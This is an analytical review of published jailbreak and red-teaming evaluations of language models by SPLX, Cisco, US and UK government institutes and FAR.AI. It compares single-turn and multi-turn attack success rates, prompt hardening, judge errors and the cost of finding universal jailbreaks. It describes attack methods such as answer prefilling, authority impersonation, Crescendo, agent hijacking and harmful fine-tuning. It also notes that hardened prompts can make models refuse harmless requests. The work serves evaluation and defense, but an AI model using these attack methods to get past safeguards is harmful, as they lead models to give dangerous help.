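The raw models all failed, and SPLX recommended its hardening tool for all of them. Its verdicts after hardening were less consistent. With the hardened prompt, Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GPT-5 in all three categories, including by 31 points on safety. Yet SPLX judged Kimi K2 unfit and GPT-5 enterprise-grade. SPLX also wrote in the GPT-5 post that prompt hardening isn't enough and that its guardrail product is "indispensable".

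SPLX's *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes* (2025) also contradicts itself. One of its key findings is that Claude with no prompt did better than Kimi's "hardened safety baseline", but its table gives raw Claude Sonnet 4 a safety score of 39.72 and hardened Kimi K2 82.70.

Raw scores are a poor guide to how a model behaves once it has instructions. In SPLX's comparison, Grok 4 had the worst raw security score but the best score with a basic prompt, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) also describes Grok 4 refusing harmful requests when the system prompt includes a refusal policy.

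GPT-5, by contrast, had the lowest score of the six models in every category in the table, with both a basic and a hardened prompt. This finding is more serious than the "nearly unusable" verdict because it concerns how companies actually use models. It deserves some caution, since GPT-4o's changing security score suggests that the test may have changed between July and August. Still, SPLX's readers would have learned more from a headline about GPT-5's response to prompts than from one about the raw model.

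### How much prompt hardening helps

For Grok 4, almost all the improvement came from the basic prompt, which raised its security score from 0.30 to 90.74. Hardening the prompt added less than three points. For Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, hardening added much more, and GLM-4.5's security score rose from 54.11 to 95.48. Claude Sonnet 4's safety and business alignment scores fell slightly with the hardened prompt, though its security score rose by about 16 points.

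The hardened scores probably overstate how well the prompts would resist new attacks. SPLX says that its tool uses the probes a model failed to rewrite the system prompt, then tests again until the model resists the original attacks. Because a language model generates fresh attacks for each run, the exact wording may differ, but the weaknesses and the methods of attack are the same. The manual's example of a hardening step is to stress that the assistant must never mention or recommend competitors, which one of the business alignment probes checks. A fairer test would use kinds of attack that weren't used in the hardening.

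SPLX also doesn't report how hardening affects ordinary users. Without a count of harmless requests that the model refused, a reader can't tell whether a hardened prompt made the model safer or only less useful. For example, a bookshop could stop its assistant from revealing any murderer by having it refuse to discuss detective novels at all. That assistant would presumably get excellent scores from SPLX, but it couldn't help customers looking for a detective novel.

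### OpenAI's response and SPLX's published method

OpenAI and Microsoft described GPT-5 very differently than SPLX did. According to CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025), Microsoft's red team found that GPT-5 had one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. When CyberScoop asked about SPLX's results, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had tested GPT-5 with StrongREJECT, the academic jailbreak benchmark.

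Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's chief technology officer, told CyberScoop that the developers "probably did a very specific set of tests which are not industry relevant". The criticism is reasonable for business alignment, because StrongREJECT doesn't check whether a bank's chatbot promotes a rival bank. It's less convincing for safety, where StrongREJECT and SPLX both test whether a model gives harmful help.

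Gojsalic also said GPT-5 was "on par with some open-source models and worse". SPLX's figures support this only for the set-ups with a system prompt. Raw GPT-5 scored higher than Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 in all three categories.

Some of the disagreement could come from differences in how the judges score partial answers. A judge that counts only refusals as passes might mark one of GPT-5's "safe completions" as a failure. SPLX doesn't publish how often its automated judge's verdicts match people's, so this is only a possibility.

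It is also unclear which model SPLX tested. SPLX's *August 2025* (2025), a list of product updates, has separate benchmark entries for GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat, but the launch post uses only the name "GPT-5".

A January 2026 copy of the post has no correction to the scores or to the description of the basic prompt. SPLX does share more data than the post suggests. Users of its platform can look up the exact prompts behind a score, see how many tests a model passed and failed, and, since August 2025, export results down to individual test cases. This is more than AIM Intelligence or Cisco offered for their launch-week claims. But access to parts of the platform depends on the customer's subscription, and the journalists who repeated the scores had only the blog post unless they asked for more.

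SPLX is still adding to its benchmarks, and its *June 2026* (2026) lists new results for models including Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.3. The 2026 version of SPLX's *Model Benchmarks* explains that the platform now also calculates an overall score combining all three set-ups. For a company that always uses a system prompt, the overall score is less useful than the separate scores because it includes the raw model's failures.

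### Other vendors' scorecards

Another vendor, Superagent, ranked GPT-5 first in its November 2025 *Safety Benchmark for AI*, with 83 out of 100. Grok 4 came fifth with 79. Superagent's score is the simple average of three metrics: resistance to hostile prompts, protection of data and factual accuracy. The benchmark tests each model as an agent carrying out everyday tasks, so its result is more comparable with SPLX's score of 57 for GPT-5 than with SPLX's score of 11. The remaining gap could come from the attacks, the judges or counting factual accuracy as a third of the safety score. The ranking doesn't show the three metrics separately, so readers can't tell which of these explains the gap.

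Holistic AI published simpler figures for Grok 4. It sent the model three sets of 100 prompts through the API, and people scored the responses. Grok 4 responded safely to 89% of straightforward harmful requests, 85% of overtly malicious ones and only 10% of jailbreaks. SPLX's raw safety score of 0.42 does not show this difference between plain requests and jailbreaks. The two firms may also disagree about how Grok 4 handles plain requests. In *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, a tester on the forum LessWrong describes getting harmful answers without any sophisticated attack, which is closer to SPLX's experience.

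Some vendors' 2026 reports disclose more than SPLX did in 2025. For instance, Conley and Chang's study for Cisco breaks results down by attack procedure and content type.

*How well do today's frontier and small LLMs defend their system prompts* is a benchmark published alongside a tool that improves system prompts. It reports the share of attacks that each of eight models resisted in three realistic scenarios, before and after the tool rewrote its prompt. Before the rewrite, the large models ranged from 0.53 for Grok 4.20 to 0.91 for Claude Opus 4.7. Afterwards, 23 of the 24 combinations of model and scenario reached at least 0.94.

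Unlike SPLX, the benchmark's developers also checked whether the new prompts made the models refuse harmless requests, and found no increase beyond the limit they had set. They were less careful in their headline, where they claim that a small model with the tool beats every leading model "used as-is", meaning without the tool. A fair comparison would give the tool to all the models.

Anzen Research, which describes itself as an independent auditor, published ranges instead of a headline score. It tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in two set-ups, one on the developer's own service with reasoning and a filter switched on, and one on another company's servers with both off. The results differed so much that Anzen considered single figures too unstable to base policy on. Because the hosting, the reasoning and the filter all changed at once, the audit can't show which of them mattered most. SPLX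 changed only the system prompt, so its design is better in this respect.

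## Larger studies the vendors published later

Since its test of DeepSeek-R1, Cisco has published two much larger studies that it didn't tie to a model's release. With more time, its researchers tested more models, sent each many more prompts, and used both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The results show how much a model's apparent safety depends on the kind of attack. But Cisco still withholds details that readers need, and some of its explanations don't match its numbers.

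### Eight open-weight models

Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, sent 1,024 single-turn prompts to each of eight open-weight models. They also attacked the models in conversations averaging five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, wrote the attacker's messages for 96 harmful goals, using five strategies and adapting to the replies. It also judged whether each attack had worked.

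| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

The average attack success rate was 13.11% for single prompts and 64.21% for multi-turn conversations. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, and SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated that range, but the ratios in the table run from 1.7 to 8.5. VentureBeat exaggerated the contrast further by claiming in a headline that models block 87% of single attacks but just 8% when attackers persist. The 87% is the average for all eight models, while the 8% seems to describe only Mistral Large-2, the worst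 of them. On average, the models blocked 36% of multi-turn attacks.

The number of conversations behind these rates is unclear. Chang and colleagues report 499 "across all models", or about 62 per model, but 96 goals and five strategies would make 480 for each. Llama's rate of 87.02% requires at least 131 trials, so 62 is almost certainly wrong for that model. A rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points with 480 trials and about 12 points with 62.

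### Fifteen closed models

In May 2026, Conley and Chang followed this with tests of 15 closed models. They sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts, 30,090 in total, and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. The table gives the rates for nine of the models. The other six, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, had multi-turn rates between 12.18% and 16.20%.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
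|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

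The two tests rank the models very differently. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had almost the same attack success rate (ASR) on single prompts, about 34%. In conversations, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest ASR of all 15 models and Grok had the highest.

Other research also finds that the order changes, though less. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, a 2026 benchmark, reports a rank correlation of 0.73 between models' single-turn and multi-turn scores, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. One model, GLM-4-32B, came sixth in the single-turn test and first in the multi-turn test. The same calculation for Cisco's eight open-weight models gives about 0.62. A single-turn score is therefore a rough guide to how a model will do in conversations.

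Cisco attributes the gaps partly to developers' priorities, writing in its post on the second study that wider gaps tended to come from labs whose public communications emphasize capability. Google doesn't fit this explanation. Its Gemma 3 1B had the narrowest gap in the first study, which Chang and colleagues thought might reflect Google's emphasis on alignment, but its Gemini 3 Pro had the widest in the second. Gemma 3 1B is also tiny, and may have been too limited to give harmful help that built up over several turns. OpenAI's models differed from one another too, with GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate about twice that of its smaller Mini and Nano versions.

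### Why conversations succeed more often

A multi-turn attacker gets several chances to succeed, which could account for much of the increase. If every try at GPT-5.4 had an independent 2.74% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0274)^10 ≈ 24%

That is almost exactly GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate. In practice, ten plain repeats would probably succeed less often, because the chance of success varies between requests. But Conley and Chang don't report this baseline or say how many turns their attacks took. So the ninefold increase, though real, doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is especially weak in long conversations.

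*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks under the same limits on turns and retries and found similar effects. Some attacks lost much of their advantage, and changing the judge substantially changed the measured success.

Extra chances can't explain why the Nova models did better in conversations, and Conley and Chang don't offer a reason. The two tests may have asked for different things. Hate speech, profanity and specialized advice had the highest single-turn ASRs, while the multi-turn categories include murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a system prompt. A model that readily produces profanity but refuses to help with a murder would do badly on the single-turn test and well on the multi-turn one. If the goals did differ, the change in a model's score isn't purely an effect of having more turns.

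This matters less for comparing models within one test, because they all faced the same prompts or goals. It does affect Cisco's recommendation to review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. That rule flags Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate, but would not flag a model that failed 80% of each test.

### The reasoning setting in Grok 4.1 Fast

Customers can run Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on or off. In Cisco's test, the multi-turn attack success rate fell from 88.30% with reasoning off to 43.47% with it on, and the single-turn rate fell by about ten points. The rest of the test stayed the same, so the reasoning setting is the most likely cause.

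Microsoft, which also hosts the model, gives some independent support for the worse result. Its customer page *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning* reports significantly higher jailbreak success on this version than on other models Microsoft offers. But Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning* reports that Grok 4.1 also scored low on jailbreak tests, so reasoning doesn't make the model safe.

Reasoning has had the opposite effect in other models. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* describes a 2025 experiment that put about 2,000 harmful queries to three sizes of Qwen3. Turning on thinking mode raised the share of harmful answers at every size, and for the largest model the share rose from 30.9% to 41.5%. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which covers a different model from Grok 4.1 Fast, reports that under single-turn jailbreaks the model answered 2% of requests with thinking and none without it.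 On malicious tasks for agents, the rates were 14% with thinking and 4% without.

Grok 4.1 Fast may depend on reasoning because of how xAI protects its fast models. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which describes the previous version, xAI puts a fixed safety policy before every conversation, and the model refuses far more harmful requests when it reasons about that policy. If Grok 4.1 Fast works the same way, turning reasoning off would remove the step where it compares a request with the policy. This is only a guess, and in xAI's own tests the previous version almost always resisted jailbreaks with reasoning on or off.

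Cisco describes its results as "base-model behavior", without system prompts or filters. But if xAI added the policy automatically, Cisco wasn't testing a raw model. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley acknowledge a similar problem with Cisco's public model leaderboard, since testers can't switch off some cloud providers' filters.

### What Cisco now discloses

The larger studies disclose more than Cisco's R1 post in most respects, but not all.

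| | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Open-weight models, November 2025 | Closed models, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn prompts per model | None reported separately | 1,024 | 2,006 |
| Other attacks per model | 50 requests, each attacked by an algorithm | Multi-turn, number unclear | About 466 multi-turn attacks |
| Source of prompts | HarmBench, which is public | Cisco's own database | Cisco's own collection |
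| Attacker | Unnamed algorithm | GPT-3.5 Turbo for multi-turn | Not named |
| Judge | Software, with some human checks | GPT-3.5 Turbo for multi-turn | Not named |
| Margins of error | None | None | For every model |
| Stated limits | None | A disclaimer about judge errors and replication | A full section |

The 2026 study is the only one with margins of error, but it gives less information about the judge than the 2025 study. Conley and Chang say the report's scope does not include how people and software labelled the responses or how often they agreed. This weakens their claim that every model still has some risk in conversations. If the judge wrongly flagged about one in 13 harmless responses, Nova 2 Lite could get its 7.89% even if no attack had succeeded. Gao's figures for HarmBench's own judge imply a false positive rate twice as high.

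Conley and Chang also warn that they deliberately included prompts with high success rates, so the results don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Neither larger study publishes its prompts or full transcripts, so outsiders still can't repeat the tests.

### How precise the multi-turn rates are

The 2026 study averages about 466 attacks per model, but only 97 conversations, with 4.8 attacks in each. Conley and Chang calculate a 95% margin of error from the number of attacks, N:

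margin = 1.96 × √(ASR × (1 − ASR) / N)

The formula treats every attack as an independent trial, but attacks in the same conversation are probably related. Asking the detective-novel model five questions about one book reveals less about its general behavior than asking one question about each of five books, because a model that gives away a book's ending once may do so however the question is worded.

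If all the attacks in a conversation had the same outcome, the effective sample size would be 97 and the margins of error would be about 2.2 times as wide. For GPT-5.4, the margin would grow from about 3.9 points to 8.6. The true margins are probably between these two extremes.

The largest differences still exceed the wider margins. Grok's 44.83-point drop would have a margin of about 12 points. Smaller differences may not exceed them. Claude Opus 4.6 had a multi-turn rate of 16.20%, compared with 11.16% for Opus 4.5. That would be moderately good evidence that the newer model was easier to jailbreak if the attacks were independent, but if each conversation counts only once, the difference could easily be due to chance.

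The results for individual subject categories are much less precise. Most combinations of a model and a category had only five attacks, so one extra success would raise the rate by 20 percentage points. Conley and Chang acknowledge this and advise against using these figures to compare models.

### What a one-day test can miss

A launch-week tester who uses only one kind of attack could easily rank models wrongly. On single prompts, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are too close to rank, with 55 and 44 successful attacks out of 2,006. A tester who sent each model only 50 single prompts would expect about one success against either. In conversations, attacks succeed against GPT-5.4 more than twice as often as against Claude Opus 4.5, and the difference holds even with the wider margins of error.

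Running only conversations would miss most of the Nova models' weakness to single prompts. Average success rates in the 2026 study also varied across the five strategies, from 20.04% for Crescendo, which Tenable used against GPT-5, to 29.89% for role-play. The gap between the best and worst models was far larger, at least 79 percentage points for every strategy. A tester with one day would therefore learn more by running a few kinds of attack on several models than by perfecting one attack on the new model. They should also report the reasoning setting, since it can affect results more than the choice of strategy.

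Larger studies can arrive too late. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* announced that both versions of Grok 4.1 Fast would leave the company's API on that date, 12 days before Cisco published its report. xAI then redirected requests for either version to Grok 4.3, which Cisco's study didn't cover. A company choosing a model on release day can't wait six months for better evidence, so a quick test is still useful if the tester is clear about how little it covers.

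### The remedy Cisco sells

The vendors still have a commercial interest in these later studies. Chang and colleagues ran the 2025 tests using part of AI Defense, which Cisco sells, and say in their disclaimer that the findings are meant to highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions". In its post on the 2026 study, Cisco argues that if no model is safe by itself, "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", and names AI Defense as a product the findings will inform.

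Extra protection is a reasonable response to these results, but neither study tested whether Cisco's guardrails provide it. Cisco could have tested this by repeating the attacks with its filters on and counting how many harmless requests the filters blocked. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang makes the more careful claim that guardrails reduce risk but don't eliminate it.

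The main score on Cisco's leaderboard also obscures the difference between single-turn and multi-turn results, which Cisco's researchers want buyers to notice. Sambamoorthy and colleagues explain that the score gives equal weight to resistance to each kind of attack. With the rates from the 2026 study, GPT-5.4 would score about 86 out of 100, which the leaderboard labels "Excellent", even though nearly a quarter of the multi-turn attacks on it succeeded. Buyers can open a model's entry to see the two rates separately.

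## Tests by governments, nonprofits and the developers

Government institutes and nonprofits, which don't sell guardrail products, also attack new models. Their results support the vendors' claim that DeepSeek's models are easy to jailbreak, but don't settle whether GPT-5 was weaker than GPT-4o, as SPLX's scores suggested. One nonprofit, FAR.AI, has estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak, which an attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure.

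### The US government's test of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to NIST, the US standards agency. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. For comparison, it tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

When CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of them and the American models to 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so the original R1 presumably did no better. Cisco was therefore right that R1 offers very little resistance.

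CAISI also found a much clearer gap between DeepSeek and its competitors than Cisco had. In January 2025, Cisco's algorithm had broken GPT-4o on 86% of requests and Llama 3.1 on 96%. CAISI instead tested newer American models, which may have been harder to jailbreak. CAISI also used a known technique that developers could have prepared for, whereas Cisco's algorithm searched for a version of each request that worked.

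TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives slightly different rates, 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models. The DeepSeek range excludes NIST's 94%, so it may come from another set of requests. TechRepublic also reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights, but it can't have done so for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which outsiders can't download. CAISI probably used hosted services for those two, as it did for closed models in a later evaluation.

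If so, filters on hosted models could distort CAISI's comparison, as they could Cisco's. But gpt-oss is open-weight too, and if TechRepublic's range covers all four American models, it answered at most 12% of the requests. Cisco's later study of open-weight models also found that a version of gpt-oss resisted attacks better than DeepSeek v3.1, in both single prompts and conversations. So filters are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

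Two of CAISI's results are easy to confuse because their ratios are similar. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than American models to follow malicious instructions. That figure is for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. The jailbreak rates of 94% and 8% are a separate result, and they also differ by a factor of almost 12.

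CAISI has no products to sell, but it is part of a government that wants American AI to win. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" in NIST's announcement. Readers could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would ever publish a good result for a Chinese model.

### A better result for a Chinese model

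It did so in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI dated its report 8 July. (The report includes a company valuation from 17 July, so CAISI must have finished or revised it later.)

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose. It sent them to each model without a jailbreak, and then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both ways. CAISI also counted the relevant keywords in each response and found that the best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's responses less detailed, which a check for refusals alone would have missed.

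Picking the best of 30 jailbreaks can inflate the success rate. If every jailbreak worked 10% of the time, the best of the 30 would score about 22% on 30 requests by chance. CAISI avoided this in its agent hijacking test by choosing the best attack on one set of tasks and measuring it on another, but it doesn't describe doing the same for jailbreaks. Inflation would have made GLM-5.2 look easier to jailbreak, so it doesn't undermine the model's good result.

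The model did worse on CAISI's other tests. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI also had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. None of the tasks was worded in an openly malicious way, and the model never refused. A launch-week tester who sent only blatantly harmful chat requests would have missed this weakness.

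CAISI tested the closed American models with their filters on and the open-weight models without any, to match what people get when they use the American services or host an open-weight model themselves. That makes the comparison useful to a company choosing between those options, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the models' training. CAISI also points out that people who host an open-weight model can remove its refusals, however well it scored against jailbreaks.

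Government testers can work quickly as well. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, allowed it to help develop software attacks. Callahan (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback.'* that they published this finding on 23 July 2026, before Moonshot AI released the model's weights. A jailbreak rate alone doesn't show how much a jailbroken model could help, but the testers also measured what Kimi K3 could do with its knowledge. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5.

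### FAR.AI's quick tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

FAR.AI, based in Berkeley, published *Illusory Safety* in February 2025, soon after the vendors published their work on DeepSeek. Its researchers attacked a large model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, along with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, by fine-tuning them, or giving them extra training, intended to make them comply with harmful requests. All four models were vulnerable. Anyone with permission to fine-tune the American models could weaken their safeguards too, although the vendors were singling out DeepSeek.

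In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, reported on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They asked for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request. They then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's own API:

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
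| A public jailbreak made for an earlier DeepSeek model | 100% | About 15 minutes | The user's message |
| Posing as a user with special authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | The user's message and the system prompt |
| Writing the opening of the model's answer | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | Both of those and the start of the response |

The attack that took the least time did at least as well as the other two. It had circulated on social media and still worked unchanged. The researchers attribute these attacks to "low-skill attackers", which is convincing for a jailbreak that somebody can copy but less convincing for the attack that took a professional team two and a half hours.

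Because FAR.AI also tested plain requests, its rates are much easier to interpret than Cisco's 100% for R1. V4-Pro answered none of FAR.AI's requests without a jailbreak, so the attacks account for all of its harmful answers. R1 would probably have answered most of HarmBench's requests without one. The two sets of requests differ, but DeepSeek seems to have trained its newer model to refuse plain requests without making it much harder to jailbreak.

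Struppek and colleagues leave out some of the same details as the vendors: the number of requests, the number of tries for each, and how they judged the answers. A rate of 99.6% requires at least 223 requests, so the sample was probably several times larger than Cisco's 50. For example, 250 requests divided equally among five subjects, with one failure, would give 99.6% overall and 98% in one subject, which matches the reported range of 98–100%. The researchers also tested no other model, so their results can't show whether V4-Pro was unusually weak for its time.

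FAR.AI's report on Kimi K3.1 Pro came out almost as quickly as some vendors' reports. Moonshot released the model on 23 October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*) and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). FAR.AI published its report on 9 November, 17 days after the model's release, while Cisco published its report on R1 11 days after that model's release.

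*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports that the model complied with 0.3% of plain harmful requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when the testers began its answer with the same short text each time. The 99.4% is the highest rate, so the average may be lower. The summary gives the plain rate next to the attack rate, which neither Cisco's R1 post nor the two GPT-5 conversations did. The 0.3% also implies at least 286 responses to plain requests.

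Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the opening of its answer, but users of an ordinary chat window can't. The finding therefore matters most for people who host the model or might misuse a downloaded copy.

The 99.4% figure may still overstate how useful the model would be to a hacker. Moonshot says it reduced the model's ability to write working software attacks before releasing the weights. If that worked, a jailbroken K3.1 Pro might comply with a request for help with an attack but give poor help.

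### What a reliable jailbreak costs

For the AI Security Leaderboard, which FAR.AI launched in July 2026, researchers looked for universal jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

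They began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. These can combine in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They tested each combination in three stages:

1. They tried it on eight requests per subject and kept it if it worked on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 other requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
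3. They ran the remaining ones on all 72 requests in the subject and applied the 75% rule.

This saves money because most combinations fail early. The cost of finding a universal jailbreak then depends on three things:

cost ≈ price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried

Suppose an attacker wants a single wording that gets the detective-novel model to name the murderer in at least three-quarters of novels. One wording in 50 is good enough, and each query costs five cents. The attacker tests each wording on eight novels. One in ten does well enough to be tested on 95 more, for a total of 103, the number that Timm and colleagues calculate an attacker would need to be reasonably sure a wording works. That averages 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per wording, so testing 50 wordings would cost about $44. Testing all 50 on the full 103 novels would cost about $258.

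The full formula also raises the cost when the successful jailbreaks are close copies of one another, because an attacker who doesn't find the trick they share won't find any of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average spend per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding one, by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206, none found in biology |
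| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581, none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

The dollar figures come from the random attacks. The expert did far better, and 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one subject on Grok 4.5. An attacker as experienced as the expert would presumably pay much less.

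An ASR measures the share of requests on which an attack succeeds, while the cost estimate measures how hard it is to find an attack that succeeds on most requests. The two can give very different impressions of the same model. More than 93% of the random combinations weren't universal on Grok 4.5, so an average over all 1,000 could make the model look fairly safe. But an attacker needs only one universal combination, and can then reuse it. Two models could also both have an ASR of 100% even if one was broken with a jailbreak copied from social media and the other took a month of expert work.

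Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues make a related criticism of attack success rates in a 2026 paper. Testers usually compare attacks at a fixed number of queries, even though some attacks need vastly more computation than others. They propose measuring the computation itself, which would not change when a provider cut its prices.

### How far to trust the dollar figures

Nonprofits can also exaggerate their results, as FAR.AI does with one result in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The announcement says $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". But $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one subject, and most of those from the random search worked in only one. Timm and colleagues found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5, even with the expert's help.

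The announcement adds that jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Grok's weakest subject, cost only $24 each. That is an average over all the jailbreaks found, including near-copies. The technical report estimates that an attacker who stops at the first universal jailbreak would spend $206 to jailbreak Grok on cyberattacks, more than on any other subject except biology. This estimate allows for overlap between jailbreaks and for more thorough checking, and is closer to what someone starting from nothing would need.

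The $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is an estimate of what an attacker would spend if about 3 in 1,000 attempts succeeded, not the price of a known jailbreak. The true success rate could be that high, at 95% confidence, even if 1,000 random attempts all failed. The figure is the same for both models, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, although the models' prices per query presumably differ. It therefore looks more like a common limit of the test than a measurement of each model.

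The cost also excludes the labour of building FAR.AI's tools, which would matter a lot to a beginner. When Timm and colleagues changed various assumptions, the models stayed in the same order even though the dollar amounts moved, so the order is more trustworthy than the amounts.

The automated judge is another source of error, though Timm and colleagues disclose far more about theirs than vendors usually do. To count as a jailbreak, a response had to pass three automated checks, for compliance, relevance and specific harmful content. When people labelled 600 responses, they found that the judge had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

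That many misses could hide some universal jailbreaks. A judge that missed 23.6% of successes would score a jailbreak that worked on every request at about 76%, barely above the 75% cut-off. In biology the judge missed a third of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would average only 67% and would usually fall below the cut-off. The judge's misses could partly explain the lack of universal biology jailbreaks. They can't be the whole explanation, because the same method found ten for the older Grok 4.3. The judge may also miss fewer of the blatant successes that a strong jailbreak produces.

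Missed jailbreaks probably don't explain the good results for Claude and GPT. The reviewers read 100 randomly chosen responses from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real jailbreaks.

A more important limit is that FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, because they would have taken too many resources to run at this scale. NeuralTrust and Tenable used that kind of attack on GPT-5. A model could resist all 1,500 combinations and still give harmful answers to a patient person in a long conversation. Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

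Even so, they disclose much more than AIM Intelligence did about equally dangerous requests. They publish the number of requests and attacks, the definition of success and the judge's error rates, but withhold the working jailbreaks. They sent the developers a full version before publication, and governments and established researchers can ask for it.

### Strong system cards and quick jailbreaks

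*State of Jailbreaks* explains that a system card can accurately report strong safeguards even if someone publishes a quick jailbreak of the same model, because developers protect some subjects much better than others. FAR.AI hosts the recording of the talk, but the attack times come from a government team at the UK AI Security Institute, where the speaker, Xander Davies, works.

Davies' team needed about five hours to break one model on a narrow set of requests about biological misuse, compared with ten minutes on other harmful requests. In another comparison, a known public attack broke one model in about ten minutes, while breaking a model released six months later took more than seven hours. Davies credits targeted work by developers, such as separate filters and extra training, rather than greater intelligence. In a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models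 were only slightly harder to break. Safeguards have improved much less for models whose weights an attacker can control, which fits the results for DeepSeek and Kimi. Davies calls attack time a rough measure, and the team had still broken every model it tried.

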